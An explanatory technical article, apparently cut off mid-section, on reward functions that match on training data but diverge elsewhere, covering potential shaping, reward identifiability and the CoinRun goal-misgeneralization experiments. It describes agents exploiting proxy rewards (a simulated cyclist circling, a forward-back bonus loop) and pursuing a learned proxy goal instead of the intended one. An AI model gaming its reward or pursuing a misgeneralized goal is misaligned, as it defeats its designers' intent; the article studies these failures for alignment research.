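# Reward functions that agree on the training distribution but diverge off it

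## What it means for two rewards to agree on a distribution

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent acts in an environment, and a *reward function* gives a number to each state it reaches or action it takes. Training changes the agent to maximize the total. Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they use an approximation, either written by hand or fitted to human judgements, and check it on a limited set of situations. The *training distribution* is that set together with how often each situation occurs in it.

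Two reward functions can agree everywhere on the training distribution and still rank other states or actions differently, so agents that maximize them may behave very differently. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes the problem this creates for learned rewards. Machine learning models typically give meaningful predictions only on inputs like their training data, but a reward must also be accurate on states the agent has never visited, because it has to steer the agent towards the good ones and away from the bad ones.

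How much trouble this causes depends on what "agree" means, and researchers use the word in several ways.

### States, policies, returns and regret

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. The environment is in some *state*, the agent takes an *action*, and the next state follows with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. The three together (state, action, next state) make a *transition*. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses actions in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, and the *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

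G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the third step adds 0.81. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

A policy also has an *occupancy measure*, which records how often it reaches each state and takes each action there. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, discount these visits in the same way as the rewards and scale them so that they sum to one. The return, scaled likewise, is then simply the average reward over the occupancy measure:

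J(π, R) = Σ μ_π(s, a) · R(s, a)

If a policy never reaches a state, changing the reward there does not change the policy's return. But the data come from one policy's occupancy, and training produces another policy with its own occupancy.

Training optimizes a *proxy reward*, which stands in for a true reward that is unknown or impractical to use. *Regret* is the return lost by following one policy instead of the best available one, always measured with the true reward, not the proxy.

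### Rewards that are equivalent everywhere

Some changes to a reward make no difference in any environment. Doubling every reward doubles every return and leaves the best policy where it was. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a less obvious change, now called *potential shaping*. Give every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to each transition the discounted potential of the state it enters minus the potential of the state it leaves. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, combine the two changes into one definition. Rewards R_A and R_B are equivalent if, for some λ > 0 and some bounded Φ, every transition satisfies

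R_B(s, a, s′) = λ·R_A(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The proof that shaping is harmless takes a few lines. Add up the shaping terms along a trajectory, with their discounts:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so everything cancels except γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The term γᵀΦ(s_T) approaches zero as the trajectory lengthens, and Φ(s₀) depends only on the starting state, which no policy can affect. The argument requires an endless trajectory or a final absorbing state, a condition that *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) restates. Final states must also have a potential of zero, because otherwise γᵀΦ(s_T) would reward the agent according to where it stops.

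Bonuses that do not have this form can go badly wrong. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 result, gives a simplified bicycle task as an example. The agent receives −1 for each step and 100 for reaching the goal. If it also receives a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction, but no penalty for steps back, then a step forward followed by a step back earns 2 − 1 = +1. The agent can repeat this forever and keep collecting reward without reaching the goal. A potential-based bonus fixes this by subtracting 3 for each step back. The slides also quote the experiment behind the example, in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards a goal and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

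Gleave and colleagues' equivalence is strict, since it guarantees the same optimal policies for every starting state and every way the environment might respond. *STARC* (2023), a framework for measuring distances between rewards, uses a weaker condition, treating two rewards as equivalent exactly when they put all policies in the same order. The numerical difference between two rewards is a poor guide to either kind of equivalence. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that two rewards can be close together and order policies oppositely, or far apart and order them identically. For example, if two options score 0.01 and 0, swapping the scores reverses the preference while changing each score by only 0.01, whereas multiplying both scores by a million leaves the preference unchanged.

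### Four grades of agreement on a distribution

Nobody can check a reward on every conceivable transition, so people check whether two rewards agree on a sample. The corresponding notion is *distribution-relative equivalence*, which treats two rewards as the same when they cannot be told apart on a stated distribution D. This equivalence has stronger and weaker forms.

The strictest form of agreement is equal values on the *support* of D, which is everything to which D gives a probability above zero. A weaker form is small average error, which Gleave and colleagues measure with the Lᵖ distance, the p-th root of the average of |R_A − R_B|ᵖ over D. With p = 1 this is the mean absolute error, and a larger p gives big errors more weight. A small average can come from tiny errors everywhere or from one enormous error on something rare.

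High correlation is a looser form of agreement. Laidlaw and colleagues call a reward a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits. Multiplying either reward by a positive constant or adding a constant to it doesn't change r. They chose this loose standard because it lets the two rewards differ without limit wherever the base policy rarely or never goes, as they think realistic proxies do.

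The last grade of agreement requires only that two rewards rank outputs in the same order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the accuracy of a *reward model* (a proxy learned from data, usually by a neural network) as the share of sampled pairs of outputs that it ranks the same way as the true reward. Accuracy doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are, but training does. Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate model can still be arbitrarily slow if the model gives nearly equal scores to the outputs that the policy is likely to produce. They also warn that accuracy on a benchmark can mislead when the policy's own outputs differ from the benchmark's.

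Each of these grades is relative to D, so changing a reward's values where D puts no weight doesn't affect the result.

### An agent with four options

In a toy example, an agent chooses once among four options, A, B, C and D, and collects the reward, so return equals reward. A dataset records each sampled option with its true reward. Each of three candidate reward functions gives the wrong reward for exactly one option.

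| Option | Share of data | True reward | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 49% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1% | −10 | −10 | **2** | −10 |
| D | never | −10 | **2** | −10 | **0.5** |

An optimizer then picks whichever option the candidate scores highest.

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error on the data | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
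| Correlation on the data | 1 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Pairs of different options in the right order | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Option chosen | D | C | A |
| Regret | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Regret once A is unavailable | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Zero error on a distribution does not limit how large the regret can be. Candidate 1 has zero error on the data, but it scores D at 2 and A at 1, so the optimizer chooses D. The agent then gets a true reward of −10 when it could have had 1, a regret of 11. If D were truly worth −1,000, the data would be identical and the error would still be zero, but the regret would be 1,001.

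With Candidate 2 the data do contain the mistake. The candidate is off by 12 on an option that makes up 1% of the sample, which averages out to 0.12. The optimizer doesn't average, though. It goes to the maximum, and the maximum is where the mistake is. One can split the regret into three parts:

true(A) − true(C) = [true(A) − cand(A)] + [cand(A) − cand(C)] + [cand(C) − true(C)] = 0 − 1 + 12 = 11

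The middle bracket can never be positive, since the optimizer chose C for having the highest score, so any regret must come from underrating the best option or overrating the chosen one. Mistakes in the other direction need not cause regret. For example, a candidate that scored D at −100 would be wrong by 90 but would cause no regret.

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give a general rule that the average error under a new policy is at most the average error on the data multiplied by the largest ratio between how often something occurs under the policy and how often it occurs in the data. A policy that always picks C does so 100 times as often as C appears in the data, so the bound is 100 × 0.12 = 12, which is exactly the policy's error. For a policy that picks D, the ratio is one divided by zero, which Jiang and Xie treat as infinite, so the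 rule puts no limit on the error. The regret bound that Gleave and colleagues prove for their distance has a similar coverage factor, and Laidlaw and colleagues measure the gap between distributions with a chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures.

Candidate 2 ranks 96% of pairs correctly and has a small mean error, yet its correlation with the true reward is only 0.15. The correlation is low because it depends on squared deviations, and the −10 at option C accounts for most of the spread in the true reward. A designer who computed the correlation would have noticed a problem, but this check becomes less effective as C gets rarer. If C's share falls to one in ten thousand and B's share rises to make up the difference, the correlation climbs to 0.97 while the regret stays at 11.

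Gleave and colleagues deliberately built a reward, called Mirage, that matches the true reward of a maze task except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. On a scale from 0 to 1, their distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.017 on data from random movement and 0.00005 on data from an expert, but 0.397 on a mixture of the two. Policies trained on Mirage got an average true return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for policies trained on the true reward.

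Errors of this kind also arise without anyone planting them. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) describes a choice in which the best option pays 0.99 on average and the others pay 0.01. The data contain 10,000 trials of the best option and one trial of each of the others. At least one poor option will almost certainly have paid out on its only trial, giving it a perfect average, so picking the option with the highest observed average finds the best one only about once in 25,000 attempts. More data need not help. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove that in some cases the expected regret is at least 0.1 at every sample size greater than one, even though the fitted reward converges to the truth in a measure weighted by the data, which gives little weight to options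 that rarely appear in comparisons.

The four-option case also applies to larger environments, because choosing one option in a single state is much like choosing one whole policy. Ten states with four actions each allow 4¹⁰, or about a million, deterministic policies, and any realistic data set omits most of them.

Candidate 3 is also wrong about D, by 10.5, but the error does no harm while A is available, because the agent picks A, which scores 1, over D, which scores 0.5. If A is removed, the agent picks D, at a regret of 10. Gleave and colleagues use a similar case to argue against the common practice of judging a reward by training a policy on it and observing the policy's behavior. If the user prefers A to B to C and the agent has learned to prefer A to C to B, the agent chooses A and its behavior looks correct until A is unavailable.

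Two rewards with the same optimal policy can also diverge when the available moves stay the same but their outcomes change. Gleave and colleagues compare two hand-written rewards in a three-by-three grid, one of which puts a penalty of 4 on a "cliff" beside the route. While every move succeeds, both rewards have the same optimal policy. Once the agent may slip sideways, the optimal policy for the reward with the cliff takes a detour with a penalty of 1. So a difference between rewards that doesn't change the optimal policy in one environment may change it in another with different options or transition probabilities.

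The optimizer in the example inspects every score and takes the highest, but real training methods search less thoroughly. Policy gradient, the main method for training language models by reinforcement, changes each output's logit in proportion to how probable that output already is, so it barely changes the logit of an output the model almost never produces. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove for a simplified class of policies that if two rewards differ only on outputs that are improbable at the start, the policies trained on them stay close together for a limited time. An agent that starts with a tiny probability of choosing D could therefore train on Candidate 1 for a while and keep choosing A.

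The time limit is a real one. For the policies to stay within ε of each other until time T, the starting probability of the disputed outputs must be no more than

2ε / (Δ · exp(10B²T))

where Δ is the largest disagreement between the rewards and B the length of the longest vector of features describing an output. Solved for T, the guaranteed period grows only with the logarithm of the rarity. Making D a thousand times less probable at the start adds just 0.69/B² units of training time. This is a guarantee and not a forecast, so the policies may stay together for longer. But it gives no reason to think that rarity protects an agent under prolonged training.

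### Why the data cannot choose between Candidate 1 and the truth

The four-option data cannot show whether a fitted reward is Candidate 1 or the true reward, because both give the same values to A, B and C. The data are equally probable under either reward, so by Bayes' rule they leave the odds between the two unchanged. A million more samples would not help, since they would include about 500,000 of A, 490,000 of B, 10,000 of C and none of D, the only option the two rewards value differently. Using human preferences instead of scores would not help either, since both rewards imply the same answer to every comparison among A, B and C.

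In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) make the general point that if two rewards would produce the same data, no amount of that data can distinguish them. They add that this is a problem only if the rewards lead to different results in the intended use. Candidates 1 and 3 both fit perfectly, and Candidate 3 is safe as long as A remains available.

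The data don't determine the value of D, so it usually depends on the form of the model and how it learns. A lookup table whose entries start at zero would leave D at 0. A neural network would tend to score D like whichever familiar option it resembles, close to 1 if D looks like A and close to −10 if D looks like C. The similarities that affect the network's score may have little to do with what the designers care about. *GIFT* (2026), a study of learned rewards for robots, warns that such a reward may assign "arbitrary or misleading values" to states outside the training data.

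The other remedy is to get different data. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) starts from the finding that a robot can detect, from statistical patterns in its teaching data, which features of a task that data leaves undetermined. It proposes using this knowledge to correct the robot's prior beliefs about those features and to choose new questions about them. In the four-option case, more samples from the training distribution could not eliminate Candidate 1 or Candidate 3, but two questions would. Asking a person to compare A with D eliminates Candidate 1, which prefers D. Candidate 3 survives that question, but asking the person to compare B with D eliminates it.

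When no one is available to ask, the optimizer can be cautious instead. Jiang and Xie describe the rule of *pessimism*, which ranks options by their lowest plausible value given the data rather than by the best estimate. D has no observations, so it gets the lowest possible score. The agent chooses A, or B if A is removed, and has no regret in either case. But if D were worth 5, a pessimistic agent would never find out.

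## What unlimited training data leaves undetermined

The four-option data never included D, so more of the same data could not show what D was worth. But a reward can also stay undetermined when the data covers every case. For example, the total score for a two-step task doesn't show how much each step contributed, no matter how many totals one collects. Skalse and colleagues worked out what unlimited data leaves undetermined about the reward, for a range of data sources.

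### Grouping rewards by the data they produce

A data source can be treated as a function f that takes a reward and returns the data that reward would produce. Two rewards belong to the same group if f returns the same data for both. The source's *ambiguity* is that an algorithm that fits the data perfectly may learn any reward in the true reward's group.

An application is also a function, g, which takes a reward and returns whatever the designer wants from it, usually an optimal policy. The application tolerates the ambiguity if every reward in a group gives the same result:

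f(R₁) = f(R₂) ⟹ g(R₁) = g(R₂)

In the four-option example, the true reward and Candidate 1 are in the same group because they give A, B and C the same scores, but Candidate 1 overrates D. This ambiguity can change the choice among all four options, but not the choice among A, B and C.

### Returns and comparisons of whole trajectories

Some kinds of ambiguity only appear in tasks with more than one step. Suppose the four options are now in two rooms. From the starting state, the left door leads to a room with A and C, and the right door leads to a room with B and D. Going through a door gives no reward, each option gives the same reward as before and ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.9. A fifth option, E, is in a sealed room that no door leads to.

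| Transition | True reward | Shaped reward | Compensated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left door | 0 | **4.5** | 0 |
| A | 1 | **−4** | 1 |
| C | −10 | **−15** | −10 |
| Right door | 0 | 0 | **−1** |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −10 | −10 | **2** |
| E (sealed room) | −10 | **50** | **50** |

Suppose someone records the exact return of every trajectory from the start. Going left and choosing A returns 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the true reward and 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9 under the shaped reward. Going left and choosing C returns −9 under both. These returns give two equations for three unknown rewards (for the door, A and C), so one number, the left room's potential, stays free. It is 5 in the shaped reward.

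Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general. The exact returns of full trajectories determine the reward up to potential shaping, with a potential of zero at the start, and a mask of unreachable transitions. A *mask* is a set of transitions whose rewards can take any value without changing the data. E is in the mask here, so its reward could be −10 or 50 without changing the return of any trajectory from the start.

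The proof concerns all the ways a trajectory can continue from a given state. These continuations can all follow the same path to that state, and the two rewards give each full trajectory the same return, so their returns over the continuation must differ by the same amount in every case. That amount depends only on the state and is the state's potential.

Designers more often collect comparisons than exact returns. In the usual model, the probability that a person prefers trajectory 2 to trajectory 1 is

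P = exp(βG₂) / [exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)]

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns and β measures how reliably people pick the better one. People are close to tossing a coin when the returns are close, so the frequency of each answer shows how large the gap is. With unlimited answers one can calculate every difference between returns, but not their absolute level. In the one-step version, scores of 1, 0, −10 and −10 produce the same comparisons as scores of 6, 5, −5 and −5. Comparisons of full trajectories therefore leave the same shaping and the same mask as exact returns, and also allow a constant shift in all returns.

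### Why comparisons of fragments determine more

A fragment of a trajectory may begin and end anywhere. Skalse and colleagues also allow an empty fragment, whose return is zero. Comparing a single transition with the empty fragment isolates that transition's reward R:

P = exp(βR) / [1 + exp(βR)], so R = (1/β) · log[P / (1 − P)]

With β = 1, people prefer A to nothing about 73% of the time, and the formula recovers a reward of 1 from this rate. The same calculation works for every possible transition, including E, because a fragment doesn't have to begin at the start. Only the rewards of impossible transitions remain undetermined, such as the reward for walking through the left door and arriving in the right room.

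Shaping cancels out over a full trajectory, but over a fragment of n steps it leaves γⁿΦ(end) − Φ(start). Walking through the left door and stopping there has a return of 0 under the true reward and 4.5 under the shaped one. People would prefer it to nothing half the time if they judged by the true reward, and 99% of the time if they judged by the shaped one. So we can determine how much each step contributed from judgements of individual steps, but not from judgements of complete results.

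This conclusion depends on which fragments people are asked to compare. If they only compare fragments of equal length, adding a constant to every reward changes all the returns equally and leaves their answers unchanged. But the constant matters when an agent can choose how long an episode lasts, since a large enough bonus per step makes prolonging the episode worthwhile. Skalse and colleagues leave limits on fragment length to future work.

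It also works only if people judge a fragment by the reward it contains, and they may not. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses whole trajectories instead of fragments, citing a 2022 finding by Knox and colleagues that differences in regret predict people's choices between fragments better than differences in summed reward. Choosing A in the left room and B in the right room both have zero regret, because each is the best option in its room. Someone judging by regret would rate the two choices equally, although A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0.

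*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) states that fitting the usual summed-reward model to answers based on regret yields the equivalent of the optimal advantage function, which scores each action by how far it falls short of the best action in that state. In a deterministic environment like the two rooms, this is the true reward after shaping, with each state's best attainable return as its potential. So if people judge by regret, comparing fragments no longer rules out shaping.

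### Demonstrations by an optimal agent

Demonstrations are another common source of data. Skalse and colleagues assume that an optimal demonstrator takes every optimal action some of the time, so any action it never takes must be worse. Without this assumption, a reward of zero everywhere would fit any behaviour. In the one-step version the demonstrator always chooses A, so D must be worth less than A. This rules out Candidate 1, which scores D at 2, but not Candidate 3, which scores it at 0.5.

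With two rooms, the demonstrator goes left, chooses A and never sees the right room. The rewards in that room are then almost unconstrained, as long as going right returns less than going left. In the compensated reward, D gives 2 and the right door gives −1, so going right returns −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8, just below the 0.9 for going left. If the door still gave 0, going right would return 1.8 and an optimal agent would have gone there. D could even give 1,000, provided that the door's reward was below −899.1. Skalse and colleagues say that transitions out of the visited states may have to "compensate" for the value of the states they lead to.

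The exact condition uses a function Ψ that gives each state a value. A new reward R′ fits the demonstrations if, for every state and action,

E[R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality for exactly the actions in some chosen set for that state. In visited states this set must contain exactly the actions that are optimal under the true reward. Elsewhere it may contain any actions, as long as there is at least one. Ψ(s) turns out to be the best expected return from s under R′, so the inequality prevents any unchosen action from becoming optimal.

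A demonstrator that makes mistakes can be more informative than one that makes none. If it takes every action with some nonzero probability, favouring the better ones in the way the standard models assume, it eventually visits every reachable state. Its behaviour still leaves undetermined shaping, the rewards of unreachable transitions, and how an action's average reward is divided among its possible next states. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends results of this kind from finite environments to much more general spaces of states and actions, where shaping and the rewards for anything the demonstrator has zero probability of doing also remain undetermined.

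### Why a fixed environment tolerates most of this

Skalse and colleagues find that exact returns, noisy comparisons and demonstrations are each enough to compute an optimal policy in the environment the data came from. Shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal, and an agent can't exploit a false reward in a place it can't reach. The compensated reward is badly wrong at D, but an agent trained on it still goes left and chooses A. It would choose D, at a regret of 10, only if someone put it in the right-hand room. The guarantee doesn't carry over to an environment with different dynamics.

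Comparisons without noise are an exception, because people who always pick the better outcome reveal only how they rank the outcomes. Suppose an agent must choose between B and a lever that gives A or D with equal probability. Under the true reward, the lever's average reward is −4.5, so B is better. If A's reward were 100, the lever would average 45 and be the better choice, but A would still rank above B and B above D. The ranking therefore can't settle whether to pull the lever. Asking people to compare gambles would settle it, since that determines returns up to scale and a constant.

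### Finite samples and missing coverage

All these theorems assume that the data eventually cover everything the source could produce often enough to give exact probabilities. They don't establish how far a data set of a given size narrows down the reward. But a finite sample can't distinguish two rewards that even unlimited data can't, so the set of rewards that fit it is at least as large.

The reassuring result needs full coverage. The masks in the theorems contain only transitions that are impossible or that the agent can't reach. A real data set also masks transitions that the agent could reach but nobody sampled, like D in the original example, and an optimizer can steer the agent into them. In practice, comparisons identify reward differences "only on the covered comparison support" (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026).

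Demonstrations leave a similar gap, because the compensation argument requires the learner to know where the right door leads, and the demonstrator's trajectories never show that. According to *Reward Compatibility* (2025), the only rewards certain to fit a deterministic expert's demonstrations, whatever the unseen actions lead to, are those for which the expert's action gives the highest immediate reward in every state the expert visits. This excludes any reward for which the expert gives up something now to get more later.

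Rare options are slow to learn about even when the data do include them. *UpliftMem* (2026), a study of how AI agents retrieve memories, gives a bound for an option that comes up with probability p, when the other options provide no information about it. After n trials, any method of deciding whether the option helps or hurts has a worst-case error probability of at least

½(1 − p)ⁿ

For an option with a 1% share, like C, this is 18% after 100 trials and 0.3% after 500. For D, with p = 0, it stays at 50% no matter how many trials are run. For tasks with multiple steps, the survey *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026) cites a proof that the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps when coverage is insufficient.

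### Assumptions that replace missing data

A designer can reduce the need for coverage by assuming something about the reward's form. Suppose each option's reward is a weighted sum of two known features. A has only the first, C has only the second, B has neither and D has both. The data on A, B and C then fix the weights at 1 and −10, which puts D at −9, close to its true value and far from Candidate 1's. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that under such an assumption relatively few comparisons can in principle settle every trajectory, but that in practice one generally doesn't know whether the assumption holds. In the example, the designer can't test it with the data on A, B and C, because only D could refute it.

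*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to people who may answer that two trajectories are incomparable, perhaps because one is faster and the other safer. It also assumes that each objective is a weighted sum of known features. With 100 features, its method needs at least 5,050 distinct differences between compared trajectories, whereas ordinary comparisons need 100 independent differences. Even unlimited data determine only the sum of the objectives. With two objectives, the learner can't tell which is speed and which is safety, and with three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives can fit the data equally well. The data are therefore enough for an agent to maximize the sum, but not to maximize safety alone.

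Assumptions about the people who answer matter just as much. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) allows for labellers whose attention varies and who have defaults, meaning they tend to pick one option regardless of its merits. If both are unknown, any reward can fit the comparisons. With β = 1, the true reward implies log-odds of 11 in favour of A over D, while Candidate 1 implies −1. A default of 12 towards A raises Candidate 1's log-odds to 11, so it fits perfectly. Asking people to compare A with D therefore eliminates Candidate 1 only if we already know something about how they answer.

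### How much the remaining ambiguity can cost

Skalse and colleagues' test gives a yes or no answer, so one reward with a slightly different optimal policy is enough to fail it. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead measure the worst-case loss across all rewards consistent with the data and choose the policy that minimizes it. If one reward scores three actions 1, 0 and 0 and another scores them 0.9, 1 and 0, the optimal actions differ, but always taking the first action loses at most 0.1.

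One test of the approach used a simulated road with three kinds of item. The learner did not know how much a person valued each kind, and had to estimate how much more the person would value one policy than another. Six pieces of feedback narrowed the difference only to between −0.62 and 1.02, and the true difference was 0.39. The midpoint of that range, 0.20, could be wrong by at most 0.82. Most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward that fits the feedback, which here could have given an error of 1.64.

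Minimizing worst-case regret can lead to different choices than pessimism. In the four-option example, suppose D could be worth anything from −10 to 10. Always choosing A could then produce a regret of 9, and always choosing D could produce a regret of 11. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret chooses D 45% of the time, which limits expected regret to 4.95, whereas a pessimistic agent would never choose D.

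## CoinRun: an agent trained where the coin was always at the end of the level

An agent trained on a reward that is correct everywhere can still behave as if it had been trained on a different reward. The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a platform video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents cope with new levels. The agent starts at the far left of each level and must get past obstacles, some of them moving, to reach a single coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the agent. The coin gives the only reward, and the level ends when the agent takes the coin, dies or reaches 1,000 steps.

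In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps. The coin gave a reward of 10 and was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin was in a random place that the agent could reach.

### Two rewards that match on every training level

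One can describe what the agent should do in training with either of two rewards, "reach the coin" (R) and "reach the end" (R′):

R(s, a, s′) = 10 if the agent first touches the coin in s′, and 0 otherwise

R′(s, a, s′) = 10 if the agent first reaches the end of the level in s′, and 0 otherwise

| Level | What the agent does | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Reaches the end, where the coin is | 10 | 10 |
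| Training | Dies on the way or runs out of time | 0 | 0 |
| Test | Takes the coin halfway, which ends the level | 10 | **0** |
| Test | Misses the coin and reaches the end | 0 | **10** |

In training, the coin is always at the end of the level, so the agent reaches both on the same step and the two rewards, R and R′, are equal on every transition. This is the strictest grade of agreement, so more levels of the same kind would not distinguish R from R′.

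### How the agents behaved when the coin moved

On the test levels the agents still avoided obstacles and enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour across ten random seeds. In *coinrun videos*, a page of recordings, a similar agent reaches the end and stays there until time runs out, receiving a reward of zero.

Langosco and colleagues plot their failure rates but don't give the numbers. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude policy that cycles between three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often in its path. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's extra 3.63 points plausibly come from being better at staying alive. Langosco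 and colleagues instead compared their agents with one for which the coin was invisible. Their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than that one did, so the coin may have had a slight effect on them.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in up to 20% of levels, and found that 2% was enough to greatly reduce the failures. A commenter on an earlier account of the work, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), estimated from the plot that 2% cut the frequency of failures to a third, and noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share of altered levels rose. In those levels, an agent earns 10 for taking the coin and nothing for running past it, so the two policies no longer earn the same reward.

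The coin doesn't need to appear everywhere during training, either. In *coinrun videos*, an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to get it wherever it was. A maze task required more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner, and it went to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

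### The actor and the critic learned different things

The agent's network has two outputs. The *actor* gives the probability of each action, and the *critic* estimates future reward, which the training algorithm uses in evaluating the actor's choices. Langosco and colleagues examined the two outputs separately.

They ran the critic on 950 images from various stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference. They then made the wall at the end permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right, even though the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. An agent trying to get to the wall should have stopped there or come back after passing through. So "reach the end" is a fair description of the critic's goal, but "keep moving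 right" is a better description of the actor's. The wall was solid on the training levels, so both goals led to the same behavior there.

jbkjr and Langosco explain that this mismatch is possible because the agent doesn't use the critic when it acts. They also tried to look inside the network with tools that had earlier indicated that a CoinRun agent valued the coin. On levels with the coin elsewhere, the tools generally no longer showed this. But Jacob Hilton pointed out in a comment that the network had trained on one version of the game and the altered levels came from another, so more than the coin's position had changed.

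### A correct reward and a policy open to interpretation

The agent was trained on the correct reward. It got a reward if and only if it collected the coin, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses, and the training process never computed R′. Researchers call this failure *goal misgeneralization*, to distinguish it from *misspecification*, where the designers reward the wrong thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin experiment to explain the distinction. One way to tell the two apart is by the score on the training reward. An agent with a misspecified reward scores well on it while doing something its designers didn't want, whereas the CoinRun agent scores badly on the reward it was trained on. A system can have both problems.

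The distinction affects how to fix the problem. R gives the right values on the altered levels, so further training on those levels with R corrects the agent. If the designers had rewarded R′ by mistake, further training on those levels with R′ would have reinforced running past the coin.

Training produces a policy rather than a reward function. Here the policy is a network that turns images of the screen into action probabilities. "The agent pursues R′" is therefore an interpretation of its behaviour, and other interpretations may fit equally well. Langosco and colleagues considered "go to a tall wall" and rejected it for the actor because of the permeable-wall test. Their paper exists in several versions. In one, the behaviour "demonstrates" a learned proxy, while in another it only "suggests" one.

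Their formal definition sets a condition for describing a policy as goal-directed. It compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, one in which the policy is an "agent" pursuing some reward R and one in which it is a "device" d following a fixed rule:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over rewards

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summed over devices

Here η is the prior weight of each reward or device. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it gets low reward in the test environment and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories there.

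Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on trajectories they constructed in a 20-by-20 grid. One policy walked to where the goal used to be. Its trajectories had a negative log-probability of 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation, so the policy's probability of being an agent was 0.9999. Another policy moved at random until it reached a memorized path. Its negative log-probabilities were 72 and 69, respectively, so its probability of being an agent was 0.07.

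They acknowledge that useful priors over goals are hard to define and that the sums quickly become intractable in large environments. The choice of prior is a serious difficulty because it can determine the answer. For any fixed policy, one can write a reward that gives 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else. Unless the prior rules out such rewards or gives them little weight, every policy looks like an agent. The definition also assumes that a goal, like a reward, is a function of the environment's states and actions. What a network has learned may not have that form, and it may not amount to any definite goal in unfamiliar states.

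Armstrong and colleagues use a simpler definition without priors. An agent undergoes goal misgeneralization if, for some reward function R′, it behaves like a maximizer of both R and R′ in training but only of R′ in the test environments. Taken literally, this definition is too broad because it includes some failures of ability, which the concept is supposed to exclude. For example, an agent that plays perfectly in training but freezes on every new level would qualify, since R′ could reward standing still on those levels.

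### Learning both rewards from the same levels

If the training levels can't distinguish R from R′, a learner could keep both and find out later which one is right. Armstrong and colleagues did this in 2023 with a proprietary method called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). They started with situations from the training levels, labelled by whether they had led to reward. Their agent then explored 50 levels where the coin was placed randomly. It moved mostly right, received no rewards, and saved the images from its first 50 steps in each level. ACE used the labelled and unlabelled images to produce two reward functions, one corresponding to "reach the end" and the other to "reach the coin".

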